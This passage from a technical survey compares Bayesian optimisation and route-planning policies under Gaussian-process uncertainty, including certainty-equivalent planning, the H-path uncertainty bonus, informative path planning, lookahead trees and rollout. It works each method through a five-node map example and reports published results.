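Srinivas and colleagues tested GP-UCB on real sensor readings that an agent could consult in any order. In one test, the aim was to find the warmest spot in an office using 46 temperature sensors. In the other, it was to find the most congested stretch of a Californian highway using 357 traffic sensors. They estimated the kernel from two-thirds of the data and compared GP-UCB with other rules on the rest, averaging over 2,000 runs for temperature and 900 for traffic. On the temperature data, GP-UCB and expected improvement did about equally well and clearly beat the other rules, which included always choosing the highest mean and always choosing the highest variance.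 On the traffic data, maximising the probability of any improvement did as well as GP-UCB.

GP-UCB did no better than expected improvement in these tests, so its advantage was its no-regret guarantee. That advantage has since narrowed, because *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) proves that a version of expected improvement that measures improvement from the highest posterior mean is also no-regret for squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. The regret bounds for this version are larger than those for GP-UCB and Thompson sampling. Adding a growing multiple of the standard deviation to the expected improvement would reduce them to the same rate.

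## Planning a route from current estimates, with and without a bonus for uncertainty

On the five-node map, the one-step rules stopped at node 2 before visiting node 4 because the first move towards node 4 was a loss. A traveller who plans several moves ahead can weigh that loss against the reward that follows. This requires a value for every reward and cost the traveller has not yet seen, and the simplest choice is the current estimate.

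### Certainty-equivalent planning

In certainty-equivalent planning, the traveller treats its posterior means as the true rewards and costs, looks for the walk with the highest net gain under those values, and takes the first step. It then updates its beliefs and plans again from its new position. Caballero and colleagues call this policy the speculating clairvoyant, because the traveller plans as a clairvoyant would, but with guesses in place of knowledge. At each step it tries to solve

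$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{j\in N(w)}\mu_r(\mathbf y_j)-\sum_{e\in w}\mu_c(\mathbf x_e).$$

Here $w$ is a walk from the current node and $N(w)$ is the set of unvisited nodes it reaches. The second sum counts an edge each time the walk crosses it.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so this formula gives the exact expected total for a walk the traveller is committed to finishing. The plan is therefore the best fixed walk for a risk-neutral traveller under current beliefs. But the formula omits the value of being able to change course after observing the first nodes. In the earlier example of two nodes in a row, a certainty-equivalent traveller stays at home. Replanning lets the traveller react to each reading, but the traveller still chooses each plan without counting the value of later reactions.

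At the start on the five-node map, the traveller estimates that every new node is worth 56.51. Four plans tie for the best, each reaching all four new nodes in four moves for an estimated total of 226.04: 1-4-3-5-2, 1-4-3-2-5, 1-2-5-3-4 and 1-5-2-3-4. None goes to node 3 first, because reaching all four nodes would then take an extra move. The map alone rules out that first move, which the upper-confidence traveller made.

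A planner also needs a limit on the length of the walks it considers. Caballero and colleagues use "a sufficiently large number" of moves, and prove a specific limit only for graphs without cycles. *An Efficient Beam Search Algorithm for Active Perception in Mobile Robotics* (2026) proves a result that gives a limit for every graph. The result applies when a plan's gain depends only on which nodes it visits and its cost is the sum of its edge costs. Both conditions hold here once the estimates are fixed.

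If the estimated costs are positive, the best plan never crosses an edge twice in the same direction. Suppose a plan crosses from $u$ to $v$, returns to $u$ by some route $B$, and crosses from $u$ to $v$ again. The traveller could instead follow $B$ backwards from $u$ to $v$ and then continue as before, visiting the same nodes with two fewer crossings. The best plan therefore has at most twice as many moves as the graph has edges, which is 16 on the five-node map. This limit applies to each plan separately, since a traveller whose beliefs change on the way may have good reason to cross an edge again.

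### The label-setting heuristic

Finding the best walk is NP-hard even with fixed estimates, so Caballero and colleagues search for a good one with a variant of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. The original algorithm finds shortest paths. It labels each node with the length of the shortest route to it found so far, and repeatedly checks whether a route through a neighbour would be shorter. The variant looks for the highest net gain instead.

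1. Give the current node the label 0 and every other node the label $-\infty$.
2. Put the edges in a random order, counting each one twice, once for each direction.
3. Take the edges in turn. For an edge from $i$ to $j$, add to $i$'s label the estimated gain of moving to $j$. This gain includes the reward at $j$ only if the traveller has not visited $j$ and the walk recorded at $i$ does not pass through it.
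4. If the result is higher than $j$'s label, replace that label and record the new walk at $j$.
5. Go through the edges $N$ times, where $N$ is the number of nodes.

The traveller repeats the procedure $\beta$ times with different random orders and takes the first step of the best walk it found. On the five-node map, each run makes $5\times16=80$ checks.

The recorded walks allow the traveller to revisit nodes without collecting a reward twice. But the heuristic keeps only one walk per node, so it can miss the best plan. The table shows the labels from the start of two runs on the five-node map, using the initial estimates.

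| Order of edges | Labels in turn |
|---|---|
| 1→4, 4→3, 3→5, 5→2 | 56.51, 113.02, 169.53, 226.04 |
| 1→4, 4→1, 1→2, 2→5, 5→3 | 56.51, 49.76, 106.27, 162.78, 219.29 |

The first run finds one of the best plans immediately. The second run considers the edge from 4 back to 1 early, which raises the label at node 1 from 0 to 49.76. When the search reaches the edge from 4 to 3, node 3 already has a label of 219.29. The direct route 1-4-3 would give it only 113.02, so the search discards that route, even though it leaves two nodes still to collect and the walk already recorded at node 3 leaves none. The run never gets above 219.29. The exact method described earlier for the clairvoyant avoids this problem by keeping a separate record for every set of visited nodes, but this also makes it take exponential time.

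With more restarts, the best plan found tends to look better by the traveller's estimates, but the walk the traveller completes is not necessarily better. In the drone case, a traveller with ten restarts earned less than one with a single restart, which Caballero and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the search. Randomness is part of the reason, but a perfect search would have the same problem because the estimates are wrong.

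Suppose the traveller on the five-node map has gone to node 4, found a reward of 44.00 and incurred a cost of 3.16. It now estimates the reward at node 3 as 60.8 and the rewards at nodes 2 and 5 as 52.5 each. Continuing with 3-5-2 looks best, with an estimated value of 145.5. Going back through node 1 and then taking 2-5-3 is estimated at 142.4, because it needs one more crossing. The true values are 173.9 and 178.8, so the second plan is actually better. The edge from 4 to 3 is the longest on the map and costs 11.18, but the traveller can't know that and expects 6.75. A traveller whose search missed the first plan, and who then followed the second to the end, would match the clairvoyant.

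The error comes from the kernel. An edge's features determine its length, but with a length scale of 1 and a constant prior mean, the traveller cannot recognise a long edge from its features. More computation only improves the plan relative to the estimates, and a better prior for costs would have helped more here.

### The H-path policy

The H-path policy combines planning with a bonus for uncertainty. The traveller considers paths of exactly $H$ moves that visit no node twice, chooses the one with the highest score, takes the first step and plans again. The score of a path $p$ is

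$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H}g_k\right]+\alpha\big(\det\Sigma_c(p)+\det\Sigma_r(p)\big),$$

where $g_k$ is the net gain of the $k$-th move. The matrix $\Sigma_c(p)$ holds the posterior covariances among the costs of the path's edges, and $\Sigma_r(p)$ holds those among the rewards of its nodes. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

Finding the best path is again NP-hard for large $H$, so Caballero and colleagues use a neighbourhood search based on 2-opt, a standard method for improving travelling-salesman tours by exchanging two edges at a time. The search starts from any allowed path, removes two adjacent edges, and reconnects the path with the first pair of edges it finds that raises the score. It repeats this along the whole path until no such swap helps. Like other local searches, it can stop at a path that is far from the best.

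The ban on revisiting nodes applies only within a single plan. A traveller can go to a dead end on one plan and come back on the next, but it cannot include the round trip in one plan. The clairvoyant's walk 1-4-1-2-5-3 visits node 1 twice, so no single H-path plan can contain it, but a plan from the label-setting heuristic can.

### What the determinant measures

The determinant of a covariance matrix is also called the generalised variance. For a single value it is the ordinary variance. For two values with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$,

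$$\det\Sigma=\sigma_1^2\,\sigma_2^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

The factor $\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)$ is the variance the second value would still have after the traveller learned the first. For longer paths, the determinant is also the product of the first value's variance, the second's variance given the first, the third's given the first two, and so on.

Consider three pairs of nodes with the same expected gain.

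| Pair | Variances | Correlation | Sum of variances | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 0.9 | 8 | 3.04 |
| C | 4 and 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

In B, visiting one node reduces the variance of the other from 4 to 0.76, so the second visit reveals little. An upper-confidence rule that added up separate bonuses would still treat A and B alike. The determinant is much smaller for B than for A, and smaller even than for C. It is largest for a path whose values are individually uncertain and only weakly correlated.

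The determinant is closely related to entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The entropy of $H$ jointly normal values is

$$\tfrac12\log\big((2\pi e)^{H}\det\Sigma\big).$$

Among paths of the same length, the one with the largest determinant is therefore the one whose values have the highest joint entropy.

Caballero and colleagues describe their bonus as a reward for reducing uncertainty, and note that a small determinant means the values are closely associated, so seeing some reveals more about the others. However, their formula adds the determinant, so paths with the least association get the largest bonus. The determinant also measures only the uncertainty of the path itself. Suppose all nodes have a variance of 1, and one candidate node has a correlation of 0.8 with a node off the path, while a second candidate has no correlation with any other node. Both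 candidates receive the same bonus, but visiting the first would reduce the off-path node's variance to 0.36, while visiting the second would reveal nothing about any other node.

### Zeros and scales

If the traveller already knows one value on the path, that value has a variance of zero and the product is zero. On the five-node map, a traveller who has just gone from 1 to 4 knows the cost of that edge, so every path that begins by going back has a cost determinant of zero, however uncertain the remaining edges are. The determinant is also zero if two unknown values on the path are perfectly correlated. Nodes 2 and 5 have identical features, so their rewards have a correlation of 1, and any path that includes both has a reward determinant of zero even if the traveller has seen neither.

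The determinant also depends heavily on $H$. If the $H$ values on a path are independent and each has variance $v$, the determinant is $v^H$.

| Variance of each value | $H=3$ | $H=4$ | $H=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.0039 | 0.00098 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 129 | 2.1 million | 277 million | 36 billion |

The last row uses the variance of the true rewards on the five-node map. With that signal variance and $\alpha=1$, the bonus for three independent nodes would be over two million, against an expected gain of about 170. With a variance of 0.25, the bonus would be too small to matter. Caballero and colleagues try the same values of $\alpha$ (0, 1 and 10) for $H=3$, 4 and 5, but unless the variances are close to 1, a given $\alpha$ weights the bonus differently at each length. Changing the units from dollars to cents also changes the balance, because it multiplies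 the determinant by $10^{4H}$, which is a trillion for $H=3$, but multiplies the expected gain by only 100.

Taking the logarithm solves the problem of scale. Each independent value then adds $\log v$ to the bonus, so the bonus grows in proportion to $H$ instead of exponentially. Changing the currency adds the same constant to every path of a given length, although $\alpha$ still has to change with the units of the expected gain. But the logarithm of zero is $-\infty$, so a single known edge would now rule out a path, which is worse than losing the bonus.

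A small change to the formula avoids this:

$$\tfrac12\log\det\!\big(I+\sigma^{-2}\Sigma\big).$$

This bonus is the information gain from the regret theorem for GP-UCB, and a value the traveller already knows adds nothing to it. Take three uncorrelated edges with a variance of 1 each and let $\sigma^2=1$. If the traveller learns the value of one edge, the bonus falls from 1.04 to 0.69, while the plain determinant falls from 1 to 0. Since the traveller's readings are free of noise, $\sigma^2$ would only be a chosen scale here, in the same squared units as the variances.

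Zhou and Ceyhan (2025), in *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields*, use a bonus of this form in a related problem. An agent has to reach a goal past obstacles that may block its way. Nearby obstacles tend to have the same status, so they model the log-odds that each one is blocking with a Gaussian process. The agent has a noisy short-range sensor and can also pay to find out for certain whether an obstacle it has reached is blocking. It aims to minimize the expected total of distance and fees. The bonus steers the agent towards informative regions while it learns a basic policy in simulation, before the real journey. Zhou and Ceyhan also prove that, under their sensing model, a reading adds less information the more readings the agent already has.

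### Both policies on the five-node map

Caballero and colleagues ran the H-path policy with $H=3$ and $\alpha=1$, and certainty-equivalent planning with a single run of the label-setting heuristic per decision.

| Policy | Walk | Net gain | Share of clairvoyant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1-5-3-2 | 175.16 | 79.8% |
| Upper-confidence, $\lambda=1$ | 1-3-5-2 | 177.03 | 80.6% |
| H-path | 1-4-1-3-5-2 | 214.70 | 97.8% |
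| Certainty-equivalent | 1-4-3-5-2 | 214.75 | 97.8% |
| Clairvoyant | 1-4-1-2-5-3 | 219.60 | 100% |

Both planners earned about 23 per cent more than the myopic policy by reaching node 4. Their walks differed only in how they got from node 4 to node 3. The H-path traveller went back through node 1, which cost $3.16+8.06=11.22$, and the certainty-equivalent traveller took the direct edge, which cost 11.18.

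The H-path traveller recrossed an edge it had just used. No one-step rule here would do that, because the move itself brings neither a reward nor information, but a traveller that plans ahead can make the move as the first part of a profitable trip. Planning just two moves ahead would have led a traveller to take the trip from node 2 to node 4 that the myopic traveller missed.

At the start, ten three-move paths reach three new nodes, and all have the same expected gain of 169.53. Assuming unit variances, the cost determinant is almost exactly 1 for each path, while the reward determinant is zero for the six paths that include both node 2 and node 5 and 0.39 for the four that include node 4. The uncertainty bonus therefore breaks the tie in favour of the paths that include node 4, the node that the one-step rules missed. A bonus of 0.39 could decide the choice only because the prior means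 were constant and the expected gains were exactly equal.

The return from node 4 to node 1 was probably caused by the neighbourhood search. The bonus cannot explain it, because by the traveller's estimates the path 4-3-5-2 had an expected gain of 145.5 and 4-1-3-5 only 96.6, and the bonus adds at most 2 to either. If the search starts from 4-1-3-5, it cannot replace the first two edges, because there is no other two-move route from 4 to 3. Replacing the last two edges does not raise the score, so the search stops there.

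Once back at node 1, the traveller could collect the remaining three nodes in several orders whose estimated values differed by less than 0.1. The traveller chose 3-5-2 and earned 4.9 less than the clairvoyant, whose total the order 2-5-3 would have matched. The result is good evidence that looking past the next move helps on a map with an awkwardly placed node. With one run per policy and so many near-ties, we cannot tell whether the bonus helps or which of the two planners is better.

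### Choosing a route for what it reveals

Roboticists use the same cycle of planning, moving and replanning for informative path planning. A robot with a limited range chooses a route to reduce its uncertainty about an unknown function, such as ocean temperature or sea ice thickness, modelled as a Gaussian process. The robot usually has a set of target locations, and one common objective is to minimise the sum of the posterior variances at those locations. Another is to minimise the log-determinant of their posterior covariance matrix, which measures the remaining uncertainty about all the locations together.

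Maximising the entropy of the places visited, as the H-path bonus does, has a known weakness. Jakkala and colleagues report that criteria based on variance or entropy often cluster readings along the edge of the area. Places at the edge have neighbours on one side only, so readings elsewhere leave them relatively uncertain, but by the same reasoning a reading there reveals less about the rest of the area. The usual alternative is mutual information, which measures how much the readings would reduce uncertainty about the places the robot has not visited. In the earlier example of two candidates with equal variance, the isolated node has a mutual information of 0 with the rest of the map. The node with a correlation of 0.8 has

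$$-\tfrac12\log(1-0.8^2)\approx0.51.$$

Mutual information takes longer to compute, because each evaluation takes time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ possible locations. *Schur-MI* (Jakkala, O'Kane and Akella, 2026) reduces this to the cube of the number of locations selected, which is usually far smaller than $n$. The method stores results that stay the same between planning steps and factorises the matrix to avoid large determinants. On maps of real lake and sea beds, it was up to 12.7 times faster than the standard calculation.

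Ott, Kochenderfer and Boyd (2024), in *Approximate Sequential Optimization for Informative Path Planning*, come close to certainty-equivalent planning in method. They give each node $j$ a surrogate reward $r_j$, based on how uncertain the robot would be if it added only $j$ to the readings it already has. They then look for the route with the highest total within the remaining distance, which is an orienteering problem. The robot takes the first step, recalculates the surrogate rewards and plans again. To find the route quickly, they use the recursion

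$$U_{i,b}=r_i+\max_{j}U_{j,b-1},$$

where $j$ ranges over the neighbours of $i$ and $U_{i,b}$ is the value of being at node $i$ with $b$ moves left. On a grid of 1,600 nodes with four neighbours each and 80 moves left, this takes about half a million steps.

Two simplifications make the method fast. It scores each node as if the robot had taken no readings on the way there, so two neighbouring nodes each count in full even though the second would add little after the first. The recursion also keeps no list of visited nodes, unlike the label-setting heuristic, so a plan can count the same node more than once. Replanning partly corrects both errors, because a node's surrogate reward changes once the robot has taken a reading there or nearby.

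Ott and colleagues tested this on square grids with 20 target locations, giving every method up to 120 seconds. The exact approach of *Informative Path Planning in Random Fields via Mixed Integer Programming* worked well on graphs of fewer than 500 nodes but could not handle larger ones. Tree search was competitive up to about 1,000 nodes. On the largest graphs, the surrogate method left the least uncertainty and took less than half as long as the next-best method. At 1,600 nodes, the remaining uncertainty was always within 25 per cent of a lower bound for all routes. Simple scores with frequent replanning can therefore come close to the best route, at least for this objective.

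### Planners from 2026

*Multi-Step Gaussian Process Propagation for Adaptive Path Planning* (Beaudin, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can teleport. Its planner guides a surface vessel searching for algal blooms, defined as places where the chlorophyll concentration exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The planner chooses the next five waypoints together and calculates how readings at all five would reduce the variance across the map. The vessel goes to the first waypoint and takes a reading, then the planner runs again.

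The planner can do this because the posterior variance does not depend on what the readings turn out to be. The posterior mean does, but its expected value after any set of readings is its present value, so the planner leaves the mean unchanged. It is certainty-equivalent about the mean and looks ahead only in the variance. It minimises the total probability of misclassifying a location, which for a location $x$ is

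$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu(x)-\gamma|}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

plus a small penalty for distance. If the estimate is 1 unit above the threshold and the standard deviation is 1, the chance of an error is 16 per cent, and halving the standard deviation reduces it to 2.3 per cent. If the estimate is 3 units above the threshold, the chance is already only 0.1 per cent. The vessel therefore spends its time near the likely boundaries of blooms, and a new reading can move those boundaries and change the route.

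In simulations with 25 waypoints, this planner classified the largest area correctly, followed by a planner that minimised variance on a fixed grid, a greedy version that looked only one waypoint ahead, and a version that never replanned. The gains were modest, and the total probability of misclassification differed little between the full planner, the grid planner and the one that never replanned. Beaudin and colleagues note that the vessel's prior map was already close to the truth, which left little for new readings to change. Computing each new plan took about five seconds, while travelling between waypoints took many minutes.

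*Hierarchical Informative Path Planning via Graph Guidance and Trajectory Optimization* (Iskandar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph with continuous routes. A graph planner first finds the best path between a few fixed points. The method then divides the spare distance among the segments, giving more to those that pass near many targets. Finally, it bends each segment into a smooth curve that yields better readings and avoids obstacles. The paper compares the method with three other planners in a small simulated area with twelve obstacles and 35 targets.

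| Planner | Remaining uncertainty | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 17.8 | 10.2 |
| Continuous, evolutionary search | 25.1 | 204.2 |
| Continuous, gradient-based | 25.8 | 92.0 |
| Graph only | 27.4 | 0.27 |

The hierarchical planner left 35 per cent less uncertainty than the graph planner and 29 per cent less than the better of the two continuous planners. The continuous planners make small changes to a whole route and can get stuck, much as the neighbourhood search probably did at node 4. On a map of the Canadian Arctic with 90 obstacles, one found no feasible route and the other returned a route that hit an obstacle. The hierarchical planner's graph stage chooses which way to go round the obstacles, and the refinement then only has to improve each segment.

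In *IA-TIGRIS*, by Moon, Suvarna and colleagues (2026), a drone keeps a tree of possible routes instead of starting each plan from scratch. It prunes the parts that its progress has made obsolete and keeps extending the rest as its beliefs change. It gathered up to 38 per cent more information than the planners it was compared with. Its beliefs are probabilities that each cell of a map contains an object, such as a car, so this result was not obtained with a Gaussian process.

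### Information and net gain

These improvements are in uncertainty or classification, and they do not carry over directly to the traveller's problem. For example, visiting either node 2 or node 5 on the five-node map reveals the other's reward. A robot whose only goal is to learn the reward function should therefore visit just one of them, but the traveller should visit both because the second still yields a reward of 61.36. The robot would also make a long trip to an almost certainly worthless node if the node's exact value were uncertain enough, while the traveller should make that trip only if the result might change where it goes next.

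Most of these robots can travel up to a distance limit at no cost, so within that limit they have no reason to stop while any uncertainty remains. The traveller, however, incurs a cost with every move and should stop when no further trip is worth its cost.

The planning methods are easier to transfer. Ott and colleagues note that their planner also accepts scores that depend on the readings so far, such as expected improvement. Posterior mean rewards would also work as scores, with edge costs subtracted at each move. The recursion would then need to keep a list of visited nodes, as the label-setting heuristic does. Otherwise, a traveller next to a high-reward node would plan to step back and forth, collecting the same reward every time.

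## Lookahead that anticipates learning

Planning from current estimates can make an agent give up too soon. Suppose site A has an unknown net gain $X$, which the agent believes to be normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 4. Three other sites have the same net gain as A. A certainty-equivalent planner counts every visit as a loss of 1, so it stops immediately and earns 0.

But a visit to A reveals $X$, and the agent can go on to the other three sites only if $X$ is positive. Each of those sites is then worth, on average,

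$$\mathbb E[\max(0,X)]=-1\times\Phi(-0.25)+4\,\varphi(-0.25)\approx-0.401+1.547\approx1.145,$$

and the whole strategy is worth

$$-1+3\times1.145\approx2.4.$$

The visit to A has a 60 per cent chance of revealing that $X$ is negative, in which case the agent loses 3.6 on average and stops. In the other 40 per cent of cases, it collects $X$ four times, for an average total of 11.4. A bonus for uncertainty, like the one in the H-path policy, could also lead the agent to visit A, but that bonus does not depend on how many later choices the reading could improve.

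The Bellman recursion accounts exactly for future learning by computing the best response to every possible observation. Practical methods look fewer steps ahead, sample only some of the observations, or use responses that are good enough rather than optimal.

### Trees of sampled readings

A truncated tree covers only the next $H$ moves. It branches over the moves available now, then over a few readings that each move might produce, then over the next moves, and so on. The agent works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best first move, takes it, and builds a new tree after seeing the actual reading.

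Ending the lookahead tree early leaves some of the benefit of learning out of the estimated value. The table shows the estimate for visiting A when the planner considers only the next few visits.

| Visits considered | Standard deviation 4 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 1.29 |

With a standard deviation of 3, a planner that looks two visits ahead stops at once, even though visiting A is worth 1.29.

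The tree also needs a good sample of readings. Ling, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Gaussian Process Planning with Lipschitz Continuous Reward Functions*, choose them systematically. For a reading with posterior mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they divide the range $\mu\pm\tau\sigma$ into $n-2$ equal intervals and treat each tail outside it as one more interval. They represent each middle interval by its centre and each tail by its inner end, then weight each of these $n$ readings by the probability of its interval.

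For site A, with $n=5$ and $\tau=1.5$, the sampled readings are −7, −5, −1, 3 and 5, with weights of about 0.067, 0.242, 0.383, 0.242 and 0.067. Each further site is worth $0.242\times3+0.067\times5\approx1.06$, so the strategy appears to be worth 2.2, close to the true 2.4. Planning on the mean is the special case $\tau=0$. All five readings then equal the mean of −1, so the planner stops at once, which is a poor choice here.

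Ling and colleagues can bound the error because they assume that rewards are Lipschitz continuous in the readings, meaning that a small change in a reading changes the reward by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They prove that the value of the best policy then has the same property. Replacing all the readings in an interval by one of them can therefore change the value only by a limited amount. If $V^*$ is the value of the best policy over $H$ moves and $V^{\pi^\epsilon}$ is the value of theirs, the guarantee is

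$$V^*(d_0)-V^{\pi^\epsilon}(d_0)\le\epsilon,$$

where $d_0$ is the data the agent starts with. The user chooses $\epsilon$, and a formula then gives values of $n$ and $\tau$ that are sufficient. The formula allows an error of only $\epsilon/(H(H+1))$ per stage, which is $\epsilon/20$ for four moves and $\epsilon/72$ for eight.

The computation required for the full tree includes a term of order $n^H$. If the agent has four possible moves at each step, a four-step tree has $20^4=160{,}000$ leaves with five readings per move and 41 million with twenty. The error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so halving $\epsilon$ makes a four-step tree at least sixteen times larger. The traveller's problem would be harder still, because moving to a new node along an untried edge reveals both a reward and a cost, and $n$ samples of each give $n^2$ combinations.

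To save time, Ling and colleagues also designed a version that builds only part of the tree. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each branch, expands the branches where the gap between these bounds matters most, and can stop at any time with a usable policy.

They tested the method on a simulated rover that harvests wind energy, averaging the results over 30 random wind fields. The rover moved between adjacent cells of a 20 × 20 grid for 20 steps. Planning four steps ahead with sampled readings earned considerably more than planning with the mean reading, which led the rover to settle in a mediocre area after about nine steps. Looking only one step ahead also did poorly. A three-step tree with a loose error bound ($\epsilon=0.8$) earned more than a two-step tree with a tight one ($\epsilon=0.06$) and took less time, so in this case a longer horizon was a better use of computation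 than more readings.

In another test, a robot looked for high potassium levels on a real farm, starting from 25 random positions. A four-step tree with an added bonus of two posterior standard deviations gave the highest total, while bonuses of ten standard deviations or more reduced it. The bonus probably helped because a four-step tree leaves out the value of a reading after the fourth step. Ling and colleagues expect the bonus to matter less with longer horizons.

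These results support lookahead but do not test the guarantee over the whole task, because the robots planned at most four of their 20 steps at a time. Unlike the traveller, the robots could also collect rewards from the same place more than once.

### Rollout

Trees grow fast because the planner searches for the best response to every reading. Rollout instead chooses responses with a simple rule called the base policy. For each available action, the agent simulates an outcome from its current beliefs, updates those beliefs as if the outcome were real, and uses the base policy to choose the next action. It continues for a set number of steps, repeats the simulation many times, and takes the action with the highest average total.

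Rollout can work well even with a poor base policy. The myopic policy would never visit site A, because the expected immediate gain is −1. But when a simulation begins with a visit to A, that visit reveals $X$, and the myopic policy then visits the other sites exactly when $X$ is positive. Rollout therefore gives A its correct value of 2.4, apart from simulation error, and the agent goes there.

Rollout would also help the myopic traveller who stopped at node 2 on the five-node map. In a simulation that begins with the step back to node 1, the myopic policy continues to node 4, so the traveller would see that the trip is worthwhile and make it. But if node 4 had been one visited node further away, the myopic policy would have stopped after the first step back in every simulation, and the trip would have looked like a pure loss. A base policy that plans routes would avoid this problem.

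Rollout is also guaranteed to do at least as well in expectation as its base policy if that policy is sequentially consistent, as Lee, Eriksson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Efficient Rollout Strategies for Bayesian Optimization*. A policy is sequentially consistent if it makes the same remaining choices when the agent restarts it partway along one of its own paths. A rule that takes the highest-scoring action in the current belief state meets this condition, provided it always breaks ties in the same way.

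Yue and Al Kontar (2020), in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?*, prove the result under a weaker condition. The base policy only has to be sequentially improving, so that restarting it partway never lowers the expected total for the remaining steps. Then, for every stage $t$ up to the last stage $N$,

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{N}g\big(S_k,J^{\text{rollout}}(S_k)\big)\right]\ge\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{N}g\big(S_k,J^{\text{base}}(S_k)\big)\right].$$

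The proof works backwards from the last stage. The base policy's next action is one of the candidates, so taking the best candidate and then following the base policy cannot be worse than following the base policy throughout. By the same argument, replacing the base policy with rollout at later stages cannot worsen the result.

The weaker condition, sequential improvement, matters for route planning. Suppose the base policy finds the best fixed route under current estimates and follows it to the end. This policy is sequentially improving because the rest of the old route stays available after each reading, and a new route replaces it only if its expected value is higher. It is not sequentially consistent, because it might choose a different route after a few readings. A random search such as the label-setting heuristic can violate even the weaker condition, because it may fail to find the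 old route again and return a worse one.

### How far to look

The guarantee assumes that the agent's model is correct, its averages are exact and its simulations run to the end of the problem. In practice, simulations usually stop after two to five steps. Yue and Al Kontar tested such short horizons on five standard functions, with the knowledge gradient as the base policy. The table shows how much of the gap between the best starting value and the true optimum each method closed, averaged over 30 runs.

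| Function | One-step knowledge gradient | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 5 | Variable horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin–Hoo | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.805 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.864 |
| Six-hump camel | 0.801 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.870 |
| Goldstein–Price | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.667 | 0.867 |
| Bohachevsky | 0.786 | 0.865 | 0.788 | 0.721 | 0.648 | 0.872 |
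| Griewank | 0.820 | 0.802 | 0.755 | 0.621 | 0.683 | 0.861 |

A horizon of 2 beat the one-step rule on four of the five functions, but horizons of 4 and 5 did worse than that rule on all five.

Yue and Al Kontar attribute the decline to errors in the model. The agent draws each simulated reading from its own posterior, then updates on it as if it were real. If the kernel is wrong, each further step of lookahead adds another reading drawn from a wrong posterior, and the choice of action depends more and more on events that will not happen.

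Lee and colleagues tested this explanation. They used a one-dimensional problem with seven evaluations, rolled out expected improvement, and ran 2,000 repetitions. When they drew the true function from the agent's own model, longer horizons did better, up to five, the longest they tried. They then kept the model but drew the true functions from a much smoother kernel, and afterwards from a much rougher one. In both cases the ranking reversed, and the myopic rule did best. Since only the source of the functions had changed, model error must have caused the reversal.

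Simulation noise also grows with the horizon. Even in the four-site example, the simulated total from the other three sites has a standard deviation of about 6.0, so the average of 100 simulations has a standard error of about 0.6. That is enough noise to make an agent misrank two options whose values differ by 0.5. An agent that picks the option with the highest average will also tend to pick one whose value the simulations overestimated.

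To reduce this noise, Lee and colleagues spread the simulated outcomes more evenly than independent random draws would. They also use the same random numbers for every candidate, so that luck affects all of them alike, and correct each estimate using a related quantity whose average they know exactly. On one test function, these techniques made the error 410 times smaller at a horizon of 2 but only 26 times smaller at a horizon of 8. Ordinary simulation would need more than 600 times as many runs to match even the smaller improvement.

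With these improvements, rollout with horizons of 2, 4 and 6 outperformed expected improvement on two functions with many local optima. It made no difference on Branin, and looking further ahead gave worse results on a simple bowl-shaped function. A long horizon is most useful when the agent might otherwise settle on a poor local optimum.

Yue and Al Kontar choose the horizon afresh at each stage, which gave the results in the last column of the table. They look ahead $j$ steps only if the total benefit exceeds a bound on the total harm from model error:

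$$b_2+\alpha b_3+\dots+\alpha^{j-2}b_j>\big(1+\alpha+\dots+\alpha^{m-1}\big)\,e_{\max}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the benefit of looking at the $i$-th step, $e_{\max}$ is a bound on the model's prediction error at the current stage, $m$ is the number of stages left, and $\alpha$ is a discount factor that gives less weight to later steps. With $\alpha=0.9$ and 20 stages left, the right-hand side is about 8.8 times the error bound. The rule chooses the shortest horizon that passes the test, or a horizon of 1 if none does. The chosen horizon was usually short, and the rule did better than every fixed horizon on all five functions. But it requires the benefit of each step and a bound on the model's error, and both are hard to supply if the explorer doubts the kernel.

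Another way to limit the damage is to use rollout to choose among rules instead of actions. In the policy search of Lee and colleagues, each of several one-step rules gives its top-scoring point. The agent simulates each rule for two or four steps, then follows the one with the highest average. This is faster than comparing all possible points, and it did about as well as the best single rule on four test functions.

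Cutting the lookahead short can mislead even when the model is right and the averages are computed exactly, as in the two-visit calculation for the four sites. In one of Brown and Smith's oil-field cases, a rule that looked one step ahead earned less than the myopic rule.

### Choosing all the responses at once

A traveller at a node can simulate a move to each of its few neighbours, but an agent that can sample anywhere in a continuous region has infinitely many candidates and cannot simulate them all. Nwankwo and Bindel (2024), in *Differentiating Policies for Non-Myopic Bayesian Optimization*, show how to calculate the gradient of the rollout value, which the agent can use to move a candidate point in a direction that improves it. This is difficult because moving the first point changes the simulated reading there, which changes the posterior and therefore the points the base policy chooses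 later. They trace this effect through each step of the simulation.

One-shot trees optimise the later choices too, instead of leaving them to a base policy. The agent fixes the random numbers behind the simulated readings in advance and gives every branch its own decision variable. It then adjusts all the variables together to maximise the average total over the tree, which replaces many nested optimisations with a single large one. This works because a later variable affects only its own part of the tree, so the best setting of all the variables contains the best response on each branch. A five-stage tree with four, two, two and one simulated readings at successive stages has $1+4+8+16+16=45$ points to choose.

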